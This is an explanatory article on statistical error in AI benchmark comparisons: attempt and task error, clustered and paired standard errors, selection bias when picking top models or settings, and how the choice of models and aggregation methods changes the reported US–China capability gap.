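In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured attempt error directly on SWE-Bench Verified. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a version of it with extra coding training called DeepSWE-preview, and Mistral's Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds (the software that carries commands and results between a model and a computer) and at two temperatures, the recommended one and zero. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000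 attempts.

The best and worst of the ten runs for each combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym scaffold averaged 23.9 percent at its recommended temperature, with single runs from 21.4 to 26.4 percent. A researcher who ran it once, as most do, could have published any score in that range. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across combinations, with a median of 1.5.

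Temperature zero didn't remove the variation here either. Qwen3-32B's runs in the same scaffold ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 percent at that setting, slightly wider than before. The setting also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average in the other scaffold, nano-agent, by 11 points, from 31.4 to 20.4 percent.

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared the transcripts word by word. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens while thinking about a bug in the web framework Django. Then one run continued with a plan to "search for" a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" the source. The first run looked inside one file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second looked through the whole directory and solved the task.

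They recommend running each agent several times, working out beforehand how many runs a comparison needs, and reporting pass@k and pass^k alongside the pass rate. They plan the number of runs using statistical power, the chance that a test detects a gap of a given size if the gap is real. With the median spread, a power of 80 percent and the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, an evaluator needs 2 runs per agent to detect a gap of 5 points, 9 runs for 2 points and 36 runs for 1 point.

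Those run counts account only for attempt error, because the calculation holds the 500 tasks fixed. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4 percent in R2E-Gym, for which the formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points per run. The standard deviation across its runs, which measures attempt error, was 1.5 points. Squared errors add, so task error is also about 1.5 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the attempt error to 0.5 points but the total only to 1.6. Nine runs can therefore establish that one agent beats another by 2 points on these 500 tasks, which is a much weaker claim than that it is the better programmer.

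None of the three models was near the frontier. Both errors would be smaller for a model that passes about 90 percent of the tasks, because its results have less room to vary.

### Related tasks

The formulas so far assume that tasks are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage give less information than one question about each of ten passages.

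Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which social scientists use for surveys of people from the same household or school. For every pair of tasks in the same group, the evaluator multiplies the two scores' differences from the overall mean. The clustered variance is the ordinary variance plus the sum of these products divided by *n*². If tasks in a group tend to succeed and fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If every group passes or fails as a block, the number of groups takes the place of *n*.

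On real results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so its 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

SWE-Bench Verified's tasks are also grouped, since they come from only 12 software projects. CAISI's published errors for it match the formula for 489 independent tasks. Unusually good knowledge of one of the larger projects could raise a model's score on many tasks at once, which would make those errors too small, but 12 projects are too few to estimate by how much.

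### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Pairing works in the opposite direction and makes errors smaller. When two models attempt the same tasks, an evaluator can subtract their scores task by task and compute the standard error of the differences. The variance of the gap is then

Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

where *A* and *B* here stand for the two models' mean scores. The covariance is positive if the models tend to find the same tasks hard, as they usually do. Difficulty that affects both of them equally drops out of the gap. In the invented example with five tasks, where the frontier model led by 25 points, the leads task by task had a standard error of about 11 points. Treating the two columns of scores as unrelated would have given 26.

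In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found a rule of thumb for how much pairing helps. When two models have pass rates near *p*, the variance of their difference on one task is about *p*(1 − *p*) with pairing and twice that without it, so pairing reduces variance as much as doubling the number of tasks.

Wang also found that attempt error was typically larger than task error once the comparison was paired. On 500 mathematics problems, the task error of the gap was usually less than half its attempt error. So although more attempts reduce the error in a single model's score only slightly, as the first table shows, they reduce the error in the gap between two similar models much more, because pairing has already removed most of the error that comes from tasks varying in difficulty. Wang found this on benchmarks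 with right and wrong answers, among models of similar strength. The gap between an American and a Chinese model with different strengths would have more task error left after pairing.

A paired comparison of two models needs their results on each task, but most published comparisons give only totals. Some published error bars also leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for intervals that measure only the variation between runs.

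### One success in ten against six

Kimi K3 succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts on the simulated network, so the exact 95 percent confidence interval for its pass rate is about 0 to 45 percent. The interval is 26 to 88 percent for the American model with 6 successes and 35 to 93 percent for the one with 7. "Exact" means the intervals are calculated from the binomial distribution instead of the bell-curve approximation, which fails with so few attempts.

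Fisher's exact test compares two such counts. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if both models had the same pass rate. That probability is 0.06 for 1 success against 6, and 0.02 for 1 against 7. At the usual threshold of 0.05, Kimi K3 is therefore significantly worse than the American model with 7 successes but not significantly worse than the one with 6. Against GPT-5.5, which had 3 successes, the probability is 0.58, which is no evidence of a difference.

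A different outcome on one attempt would also have changed the result. The probability in the comparison with the model that had 6 successes would have been 0.01 if Kimi K3 had failed all ten attempts, and 0.17 if it had succeeded twice.

Pooling the two American models, with 13 successes in 20, brings the probability below 0.01. But those two were chosen to represent the American side because they did best, and picking the highest scores exaggerates a lead.

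The other test that UK AISI and CAISI ran gives firmer support to the claim that Kimi K3 performs significantly below the frontier. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not get as far as running its own code on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. The probability of such a split by chance is less than one in a million.

Some evaluators defend very small tests because a model can't guess its way through a 32-step task, so one success already means a lot. Wang partly agrees, since nobody would object to a sample of one if an AI system solved an important open problem in mathematics. But he argues that the ordinary statistical standards apply again after the initial surprise. Kimi K3's one success proves that the model can complete this attack, but it is little evidence of how often the model would succeed. Further attempts at the same network could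 not show how Kimi K3 would do on a different one.

### The errors in CAISI's table

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 puts a "±" value after each of the nine benchmark scores. These values appear to be standard errors. The captions of the report's score charts describe the error bars that way, and the standard error formula gives 2.0 points for GLM-5.2's 91.4 percent on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, which matches the table. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI instead uses "±" for 95 percent intervals on the aggregate scores.

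The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores and errors, without pairing. A negative lead means that GLM-5.2 scored higher.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Lead of Opus 4.8 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 16.7 | 14 to 20 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 9.1 | 1 to 17 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 19.0 | 7 to 31 |
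| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 11.8 | 7 to 17 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 5.0 | −3 to 13 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | −0.5 | −6 to 5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | −1.5 | −4 to 1 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 97.3 ± 1.1 | 1.8 | −2 to 5 |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | −2.1 | −5 to 1 |

PortBench has the largest standard errors of the nine benchmarks, but its 19-point gap is still real because it is more than three times the standard error of the difference (6.0). The difference on GPQA-Diamond is negligible. The scores correspond to 181 and 180 correct answers out of 198, so GLM-5.2 leads by one question.

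Each of the nine rows in a table like this is a chance to find a gap that is only luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports a simulation of four equally good models in which testing all six pairs separately produced at least one false "winner" 19 percent of the time, when the intended rate was 5 percent. The paper also compares six real models with close scores on 1,497 shared questions. Five of the 15 pairs looked significantly different, but only three still did after a correction for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. Applied to the nine rows above, it leaves Opus 4.8 with clear leads on ExploitBench, PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified, but its lead on CTF-Archive-Diamond is no longer significant.

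Some of the printed errors are probably too small. Every score on PUMaC, a set of 55 mathematics problems, is a whole number of successes out of 220, which suggests four attempts at each problem. But the errors match those of 220 independent tasks. Miller warns against treating repeated attempts at one problem as independent tasks. In his example with evenly spread pass rates, pooling four attempts makes the standard error too small by a factor of 1.4. This changes little on the mathematics tests, because the models are level there.

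Treating results as independent could matter more on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit. CAISI doesn't explain how it calculated its errors, but for all four models that have a printed error, the figure fits a calculation that treats 1,968 results (41 vulnerabilities times 16 flags times three attempts) as independent. The flags for each vulnerability mark successive stages of the same exploit, so they are far from independent. A later result also hints that the true errors are larger. In July, a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24 percent, 2.6 points above its earlier score. That difference is almost three times the printed error, though the two agencies may have changed the set-up in between.

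If each model's scores on the 41 holes have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of an unpaired gap is 5.5 points. Opus 4.8's lead of 16.7 points over GLM-5.2 is three times that error. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2, 32 percent against 24, would be only about one and a half times the error, but more than five times the error if every flag counted as independent. Results for each hole would settle how large the error is by allowing a paired and clustered calculation.

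None of these errors accounts for how the evaluator set up the tests. On the mathematics tests, just switching to Z.ai's recommended prompt changed the scores by several times the reported error.

### How many tasks a three-point gap needs

An evaluator can turn the formulas around and calculate how many tasks a comparison needs. In Miller's version,

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / *δ*²

where *δ* is the gap she wants to detect and *V* is the variance of the difference between the models on one task. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent.

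If two models have pass rates near 80 percent and differ by 3 points, an evaluator who has only the totals gets *V* = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 and needs about 2,800 tasks for each model. Pairing halves *V* to 0.16 under Wang's rule of thumb. The table's rows with more attempts are calculated on the assumption that a fifth of that variance is task error, the upper end of what Wang typically found on the mathematics problems.

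| Design | Tasks needed | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|
| Totals only, one attempt per task | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Paired, one attempt | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Paired, four attempts | 560 | 2,200 |
| Paired, ten attempts | 390 | 3,900 |
| Paired, unlimited attempts | 280 | unlimited |

Pairing, or testing both models on the same tasks, halves the number of tasks and attempts needed. Repeated attempts at each task reduce the number of tasks needed further but raise the total number of attempts, so they make sense when tasks are scarce, such as when experts have to build each one by hand.

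In his own example, Miller assumes that the two models' pass rates on individual tasks have a correlation of 0.5, and finds that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 tasks even when attempt error is zero. The difference between 969 and 280 comes from the assumed correlation, which reflects how much the same tasks are hard for both models. An evaluator with task-level results can measure that correlation instead of assuming it.

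Few of the benchmarks in CAISI's table come near these sizes. With 489 tasks and pass rates near 80 percent, SWE-Bench Verified can reliably detect gaps of about 7 points when only total scores are compared, and about 5 points when results are paired by task. For a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, Miller calculates that going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited attempts would lower it only to 6.6. He assumes pass rates spread evenly around 50 percent, but real scores on GPQA-Diamond are near 91 percent. At that level, the smallest detectable gap with one attempt and no pairing is about 8 points, and a model has only 9 points left to gain.

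Larger benchmarks have the same problem with smaller gaps. A 2-point difference between a frontier and a follower model makes headlines, but according to the introduction to *evalci* (2026), a software library for paired and clustered comparisons, a gap of that size on a few thousand items is often within the noise.

### Kimi K3's single benchmark

CAISI's aggregate scores combine several benchmarks on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 ± 28, so each interval is much smaller than the 460-point gap. Both models attempted hundreds of tasks from several fields.

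In the joint assessment's chart of cyber ability, Kimi K3 has a wider interval than any other model. UK AISI and CAISI say this is because its score rests only on ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. On this kind of scale, a task that a model passes with probability *p* adds *p*(1 − *p*), at most 0.25, to the information about its ability. If each task gave one pass or fail, 41 tasks would therefore give a 95 percent interval of at least roughly ±106 points, nearly four times as wide as DeepSeek V4 Pro's. At the edges of that interval, the odds of success would be almost double or just over half the central estimate. Partial credit and repeated attempts add some information, but less than their number suggests, for the same reason that the 16 flags aren't independent.

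All 41 ExploitBench tasks involve one JavaScript engine, so even a correct interval would not account for how the gap differs on other cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by a factor of 2.3 in odds on ExploitBench and 1.4 on the hacking challenges of CTF-Archive-Diamond. If CAISI had tested GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench alone, its cyber gap to Opus 4.8 would have looked larger than it does with both benchmarks.

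## Which models stand for a country or a laboratory

GLM-5.2's gap on ExploitBench also depends on which American model an evaluator compares it with. In CAISI's tests the Chinese model scored 21.4 percent, 16.7 points behind Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 19.3 behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 35.8 behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use. Its mean score over all nine benchmarks in CAISI's table is 6.6, 11.6 and 13.9 points behind the same three models.

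An evaluator could also take the best American score on each benchmark. Mythos Preview has the highest American score on five of the nine and GPT-5.5 on four. These nine scores average 85.8 percent, 15.2 points above GLM-5.2's average. No single model averages 85.8 percent, but a customer who can switch models between jobs gets close to it.

### The candidates

Most evaluators represent a country by actual models, and they have several ways of picking them.

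- The best single model shows the most that a country's developers can do. Security agencies usually want to know this, because an attacker needs only one capable model.
- The mean of the top few models shows whether the country has strength behind its leader. One exceptional release moves it less.
- The mean of each laboratory's best model compares typical leading developers. It suits questions about an industry, such as who would be left if the top company stumbled.
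- The mean or median of all models describes a typical release, including small, cheap models that their makers never meant to compete for first place.
- The running frontier is the best score that any model of the group has reached up to each date. It shows how a gap changes over time, and evaluators need it to express a gap in months.

CAISI and Epoch AI both use the running frontier. CAISI counts a model as frontier if it beats every earlier model from its own country. Epoch AI picks the models that had "the highest ECI among models from their country upon release", where ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, its combined score from many benchmarks. Epoch AI then drops the first model on each country's list, Meta's LLaMA-65B and the Chinese Baichuan1-7B, because its data start in January 2023 and these models were probably not at the true frontier.

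### Epoch AI's table of December 2025

Epoch AI published the data behind its comparison of American and Chinese models, so anyone can try each rule on the same scores. GPT-5 is fixed at 150 points on the index. The newest model in the table is Gemini 3 Flash, released on 17 December 2025. These are the five highest scores from each country, with 90 percent intervals.

| American model | Index | Chinese model | Index |
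|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 153.99 (151.5 to 159.4) | Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 145.28 (139.8 to 153.2) |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 152.87 (150.3 to 156.4) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | 145.26 (141.9 to 148.4) |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 152.03 (148.8 to 157.2) | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 145.05 (142.8 to 147.0) |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 150.34 (147.4 to 152.5) | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (DeepSeek) | 144.66 (141.4 to 148.6) |
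| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 150.24 (148.4 to 151.9) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 144.60 (141.0 to 147.2) |

Four more American laboratories matter for some of the rules. Their best models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (149.93), xAI's Grok 4 (147.42), Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (132.69) and Microsoft's Phi-4 (130.76).

| Group representative | US | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 153.99 | 145.28 | 8.7 |
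| Mean of the top three | 152.96 | 145.20 | 7.8 |
| Mean of the top five | 151.89 | 144.97 | 6.9 |
| Mean of the top ten | 150.23 | 142.85 | 7.4 |
| Mean of laboratories' best: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI against Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek | 150.84 | 145.00 | 5.8 |
| The same, with Meta | 147.21 | 145.00 | 2.2 |
| The same, with Meta and Microsoft | 144.47 | 145.00 | −0.5 |
| Mean of all models published in 2025 | 142.45 | 141.67 | 0.8 |
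| Median of all models published in 2025 | 142.21 | 142.32 | −0.1 |

The gap runs from almost 9 points to slightly less than nothing, and every row uses the same index scores.

The top-five mean doesn't show how concentrated the American lead was. All five American models came from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and three of them were OpenAI releases from a single autumn. DeepSeek's two entries are an experimental version and its successor, released two months apart. A laboratory can fill several places in a top five without improving, by publishing many versions of a strong model. The gap widens again at ten models because China had fewer strong ones. China's tenth-best model, DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, scored 139.33, while the tenth American model, OpenAI's o3, scored 146.76.

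The laboratory average depends mostly on which laboratories count as leading. Meta was one of the largest AI developers in 2025, so leaving it out of an American average needs a reason. Including it narrows the gap by 3.6 points. Microsoft released Phi-4, a deliberately small model, on 12 December 2024, so it is left out if the average covers only the 12 months before the end of the table. Extending that period to 13 months adds Phi-4 and puts China ahead.

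According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark scores, which is probably why the December table has no scores for the Chinese laboratory Z.ai. When Epoch AI recalculated the index in 2026, it had enough data to give Z.ai's GLM-4.6 a score of 141.38. In the recalculated scores for models released by mid-December, the four American laboratories lead the three Chinese ones by 5.3 points on average, and by 6.4 points once Z.ai is included in the Chinese average. A country can therefore look weaker because evaluators have tested more of its laboratories.

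Meta's effect didn't last either. Its Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 155.11, about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from two months earlier.

The averages over all 2025 models compare 36 American models with 12 Chinese ones. The American models include many small ones, such as GPT-4.1 nano, which scored 130.49. OpenAI released GPT-5 in three sizes that scored 150.00, 144.19 and 139.77, a wider spread than the gap between the best American and Chinese models. A country could raise its average by releasing fewer small models, without making any model better. These two rows therefore mostly reflect which models each country's laboratories choose to release, and give little evidence of which country is ahead.

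Comparisons between laboratories have the same problem. DeepSeek's best model in this table scored 144.66. OpenAI is about 7 points ahead if GPT-5.2 (152.03) stands for the company, and about 5 points behind if its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b (139.64) does.

The 2026 recalculation also changed which model ranked highest for each country in December 2025. Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new results arrive, so old scores change. The December table had treated GPT-5.2 Pro as a setting of GPT-5.2. The recalculation listed it as a separate model, and it became the top American model with a score of 154.19. DeepSeek-V3.2 became the top Chinese model with 146.46, while Qwen3-Max fell to 144.94. The gap for that month shrank from 8.7 points to 7.7.

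### The gap on different days

With a running frontier, the gap changes each time either country sets a record. These are some of the changes in 2025, based on the release dates in the December table.

| Date | What happened | Best US | Best Chinese | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | o1 and DeepSeek-V3 lead | 142.28 | 136.51 | 5.8 |
| 20 January | DeepSeek-R1 released | 142.28 | 139.33 | 3.0 |
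| 16 April | o3 released | 146.76 | 139.33 | 7.4 |
| 25 July | Qwen3-235B Thinking released | 148.75 | 145.26 | 3.5 |
| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro released | 153.99 | 145.28 | 8.7 |

The gap was 5.1 points on 17 November and 8.7 a day later. Its daily average from 1 January to 17 December was 5.4. The top-scoring model now changes quickly. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. A publisher who reports the gap just after an American release will usually report a larger one than a publisher who waits until a Chinese lab releases a competing model.

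CAISI smooths this out by fitting a straight trend line to each country's frontier models from o1 onwards. The same method applied to Epoch AI's December scores puts the American line at 154.1 on 17 December and the Chinese line at 148.3, a gap of 5.8. This gap is smaller than the one between the best models because the last Chinese record dated from September and the Chinese line keeps rising after that. The continued rise is a reasonable guess about the underlying pace, but no Chinese model in the table had scored as high as 148.

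The gap also depends on when a model starts to count. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it the following April. If o3 counts from its announcement, and was already as good as the released version, the gap after DeepSeek-R1 came out was 7.4 points instead of 3.0.

### Why the highest score tends to be too high

Every score contains some luck, and the model with the highest score is more likely than the others to have had good luck. Statisticians call the resulting upward error the selection bias of the maximum. Suppose several models are equally capable and an evaluator measures each with an independent error of the same size. The highest score then exceeds the true ability by this much on average:

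| Equal candidates | Expected excess, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

Picking each country's highest score tends to overstate its best model. If both countries have the same number of close candidates and the same size of error, the excess cancels out of the gap. If the errors are the same size but one country has more candidates, that country gains. The highest of ten scores from equally capable models exceeds their true score by 1.54 standard errors on average, and the highest of two by 0.56. With a standard error of 3 points, the country with ten candidates gains 2.9 points on the country with two.

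The excess shrinks quickly when one model is truly better. If two candidates' true abilities differ by two standard errors, the excess is only 0.05 standard errors, because the better model nearly always scores highest. Averaging the top few models reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The mean of the top five out of ten equally able candidates is still 0.74 standard errors too high.

In the December table, five Chinese models lie within 0.7 points of each other, and their intervals imply standard errors of roughly 1 to 4 points. Qwen3-Max came first by 0.02 points and has the widest interval of the five. Among close candidates, the one with the noisiest score is the most likely to come first or last. Qwen3-Max's fall in the 2026 recalculation fits that pattern.

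If five equally capable models each had a standard error of 2 points and their errors were independent, their scores would typically spread over nearly 5 points, and the highest would overstate their capability by an average of 2.3. The real excess was probably smaller, because the models must share part of their error, and a shared error can't change which model comes first. They share it because the index measures every model by its distance from the same two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

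An evaluator can avoid most of the bias by choosing the representative model with one set of results and measuring it with another. If the model was chosen because of a lucky score, its second score will tend to be lower.

### The best of several settings

The same bias can enter before anyone compares models. Many models have settings for thinking effort, which control how much text a model writes for itself before it answers. Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on each benchmark across these settings and the companies that host the model, "to capture the upper end of each model's capabilities". It combines only versions with the same name and release date.

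Mordi, a writer for the website Aigazine, described this in 2026 as a change from scoring each configuration separately, which had counted some models several times. Epoch AI may have made part of the change earlier, since the December 2025 table already has one index value for all of a model's settings.

The number of settings listed per model varies a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears six times in the December table, with different amounts of thinking, while Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3 Pro each appear once. Extra settings therefore can't explain why Gemini 3 Pro led.

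Picking the best of several settings inflates a model's score through luck, by an amount that depends on the benchmark. All settings face the same tasks, so only random variation between attempts matters. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical run-to-run spread of 1.5 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which would make the best of five equally good settings score about 1.7 points too high. On a set of 30 problems, each of which the model has a 50% chance of solving, the excess could reach 10 points. Combining many benchmarks doesn't remove this error, because it goes in the same direction on all of them.

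But settings are rarely equally good. More thinking often helps, and then the maximum score mostly reflects a real difference between settings. A user who knows which setting works best will get that performance. CAISI avoids the problem for GLM-5.2 by using its developer's recommended settings, with maximum thinking.

Developers also choose which results to report. Some of Epoch AI's data come from companies' own reports, and its *FAQ* acknowledges that these might be cherry-picked. To counter this, Epoch AI also uses its own tests and independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they favor the developer. It cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize more for benchmarks than developers of closed models do. If so, the gap between open and closed models could be larger than it looks.

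### Private variants on the Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) applied this argument to the Arena, the leaderboard behind Stanford HAI's figure of 2.7 percent. It examined 2 million head-to-head votes covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It reported that an undisclosed policy let a small group of providers test many variants privately and publish only the best one. In the most extreme case it found, one provider tested 27 private variants before a release.

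The Arena's operators rejected the charge of favouritism. They replied that any provider may submit as many public and private variants as it likes, as long as there is capacity, and that larger laboratories naturally submit more. According to The Decoder, a German technology news site, they also said it is a good thing if testing helps developers match what millions of people prefer.

That defence is right about part of the gain. If 27 variants really differ and the provider releases the one people like best, users get a better model and the higher score is deserved. The bias is only the part of the gain that comes from luck in the votes. The operators' equal-access policy doesn't remove this bias, because providers that submit the most variants still have an advantage.

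The two sides disagreed about how large the gain from luck is. A simulation in the paper showed a gain of 100 points after 20 variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned reply that appears to come from the Arena, objected that the simulation only drew numbers from a bell curve, so the chosen spread determined the result. The reply's own simulation of identical submissions found an effect at most a tenth as large.

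The table of expected excesses shows what standard error each side assumed. The top score among 20 equally good candidates is on average 1.87 standard errors too high, so a gain of 100 points needs a standard error of about 53, and a gain of 10 points needs one of about 5. The real standard errors at the time were probably between the two. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* discusses one model submitted twice, which scored 1,069 (±27) and 1,054 (about ±20). If those are 95 percent intervals, the standard errors are about 14 and 10, and the top score among 20 such submissions would be 19 to 26 points too high on average.

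LMArena cited the overlap of these intervals as proof that the difference was only noise. It was noise, but a provider can still benefit from it by publishing only the higher of two scores. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points in March 2026. If one side had an uncorrected advantage of 20 points from private testing, that would account for about half of the lead. More votes after release shrink the advantage, provided the leaderboard drops the votes from the private test.

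### Which models may count

Eligibility rules can matter more than any of the averages. If only open-weight models count, the best American entry in the December table is gpt-oss-120b at 139.64 and the best Chinese one is Qwen3-235B Thinking at 145.26. China then leads by 5.6 points.

Including restricted models, by contrast, widens the gap. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2's gap to Mythos Preview is nearly twice its gap to GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview belongs in a comparison of what the two countries' laboratories can build, but not in one of what ordinary customers can use.

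Models that outsiders cannot test are harder to include in a comparison. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported in November that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. If so, public scores understate the American lead, unless Chinese laboratories are holding back as much. Outsiders do not have the scores to check this. Epoch AI's 2026 table lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and gives it no index score.

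CAISI also tested the American models in a form the public doesn't get. To measure the most each model can do, it had the system-level safeguards switched off for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. These safeguards are filters around a model that block dangerous requests, and switching them off leaves the model's trained refusals in place. On ten ExploitBench tasks with the public safeguards in place, GLM-5.2 never refused. An attacker with an ordinary account would therefore find a smaller American lead in hacking than the capability scores suggest, and might find none where the filters stop the American model early.

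Even a model's country can be uncertain. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent company. Epoch AI's December table lists Google DeepMind's models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, while its 2026 table lists them under the United States alone. If Google DeepMind counts as British, the best American model is GPT-5.2, which is 2 points behind Britain's best, and the American lead over China falls from 8.7 points to 6.8. Comparing the means of each country's top five models gives a lead of 5.5 points. Comparing the means of each laboratory's best model gives 4.8, with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI representing the United States. Epoch AI's statement that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States holds only if joint entries count as American.

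## Combining several benchmarks into one score

Those comparisons used a single index score for each model, which Epoch AI had already computed from many benchmarks. The way an evaluator combines benchmarks can change a gap as much as the choice of models does. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro illustrates this well because it lists the separate scores. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five domains and compared it with several others, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The scores are percentages.

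| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 32 | 39 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78 | 44 | 34 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 74 | 7 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 46 | 33 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 90 | 6 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 74 | 5 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 97 | 3 |
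| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 96 | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 96 | 0 |

Here are four ways to combine these results into one number. The right-hand column gives the corresponding numbers for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which CAISI also tested.

| Way of combining | GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek | Opus 4.6's lead over DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the nine gaps | 6 points | 1 point |
| Mean of the nine gaps | 14.4 points | 4.8 points |
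| Mean within each domain, then across the five domains | 20.0 points | 7.7 points |
| CAISI's statistical model | 460 scale points (14 times the odds) | 199 scale points (3 times the odds) |

CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 account for 106 of the 130 points that the nine gaps add up to, and without them GPT-5.5's mean lead falls to 4 points. Leaving out the three mathematics tests instead raises the mean lead to 20.7 points, because both models solve nearly everything on them. The median lead would still be 6 points if DeepSeek had scored zero on the three tests where it did worst.

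### Plain averages and hand-set weights

A plain mean implicitly weights each domain by its share of the benchmarks. Mathematics has three of the nine tests and cyber has one, so mathematics counts three times as much. Adding a tenth benchmark on which the models scored equally would cut the mean gap from 14.4 to 13 points.

Averaging within domains first prevents this, but it gives a large weight to any test that is the only one in its domain. CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 each carry 20 percent of the weight, while each mathematics test carries under 7 percent. This method also treats abstract puzzles as equal in importance to all of software engineering, which is a judgement about what AI is for.

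Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, publishes the weights it chose for its Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four categories worth 25 percent each: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The weights differ within a category. AA-Briefcase, in which models carry out office projects, counts for 15 percent of the index, while AutomationBench-AA, in which they operate business software, counts for 5 percent.

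Some results need converting before they can be averaged. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, a rating system used in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore becomes a lead of 5 points out of 100 on that benchmark and 0.75 points on the index. If the company had divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would count twice as much.

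The company also revises the index to keep up with the models. At the end of April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 60 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 52. In June Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three evaluations with harder versions, removed one and gave more weight to tasks in which models act as agents. GPT-5.5 then scored 55 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44, so the gap between them grew from 8 points to 11 in under two months. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model, went from 2 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro to 1 point behind it.

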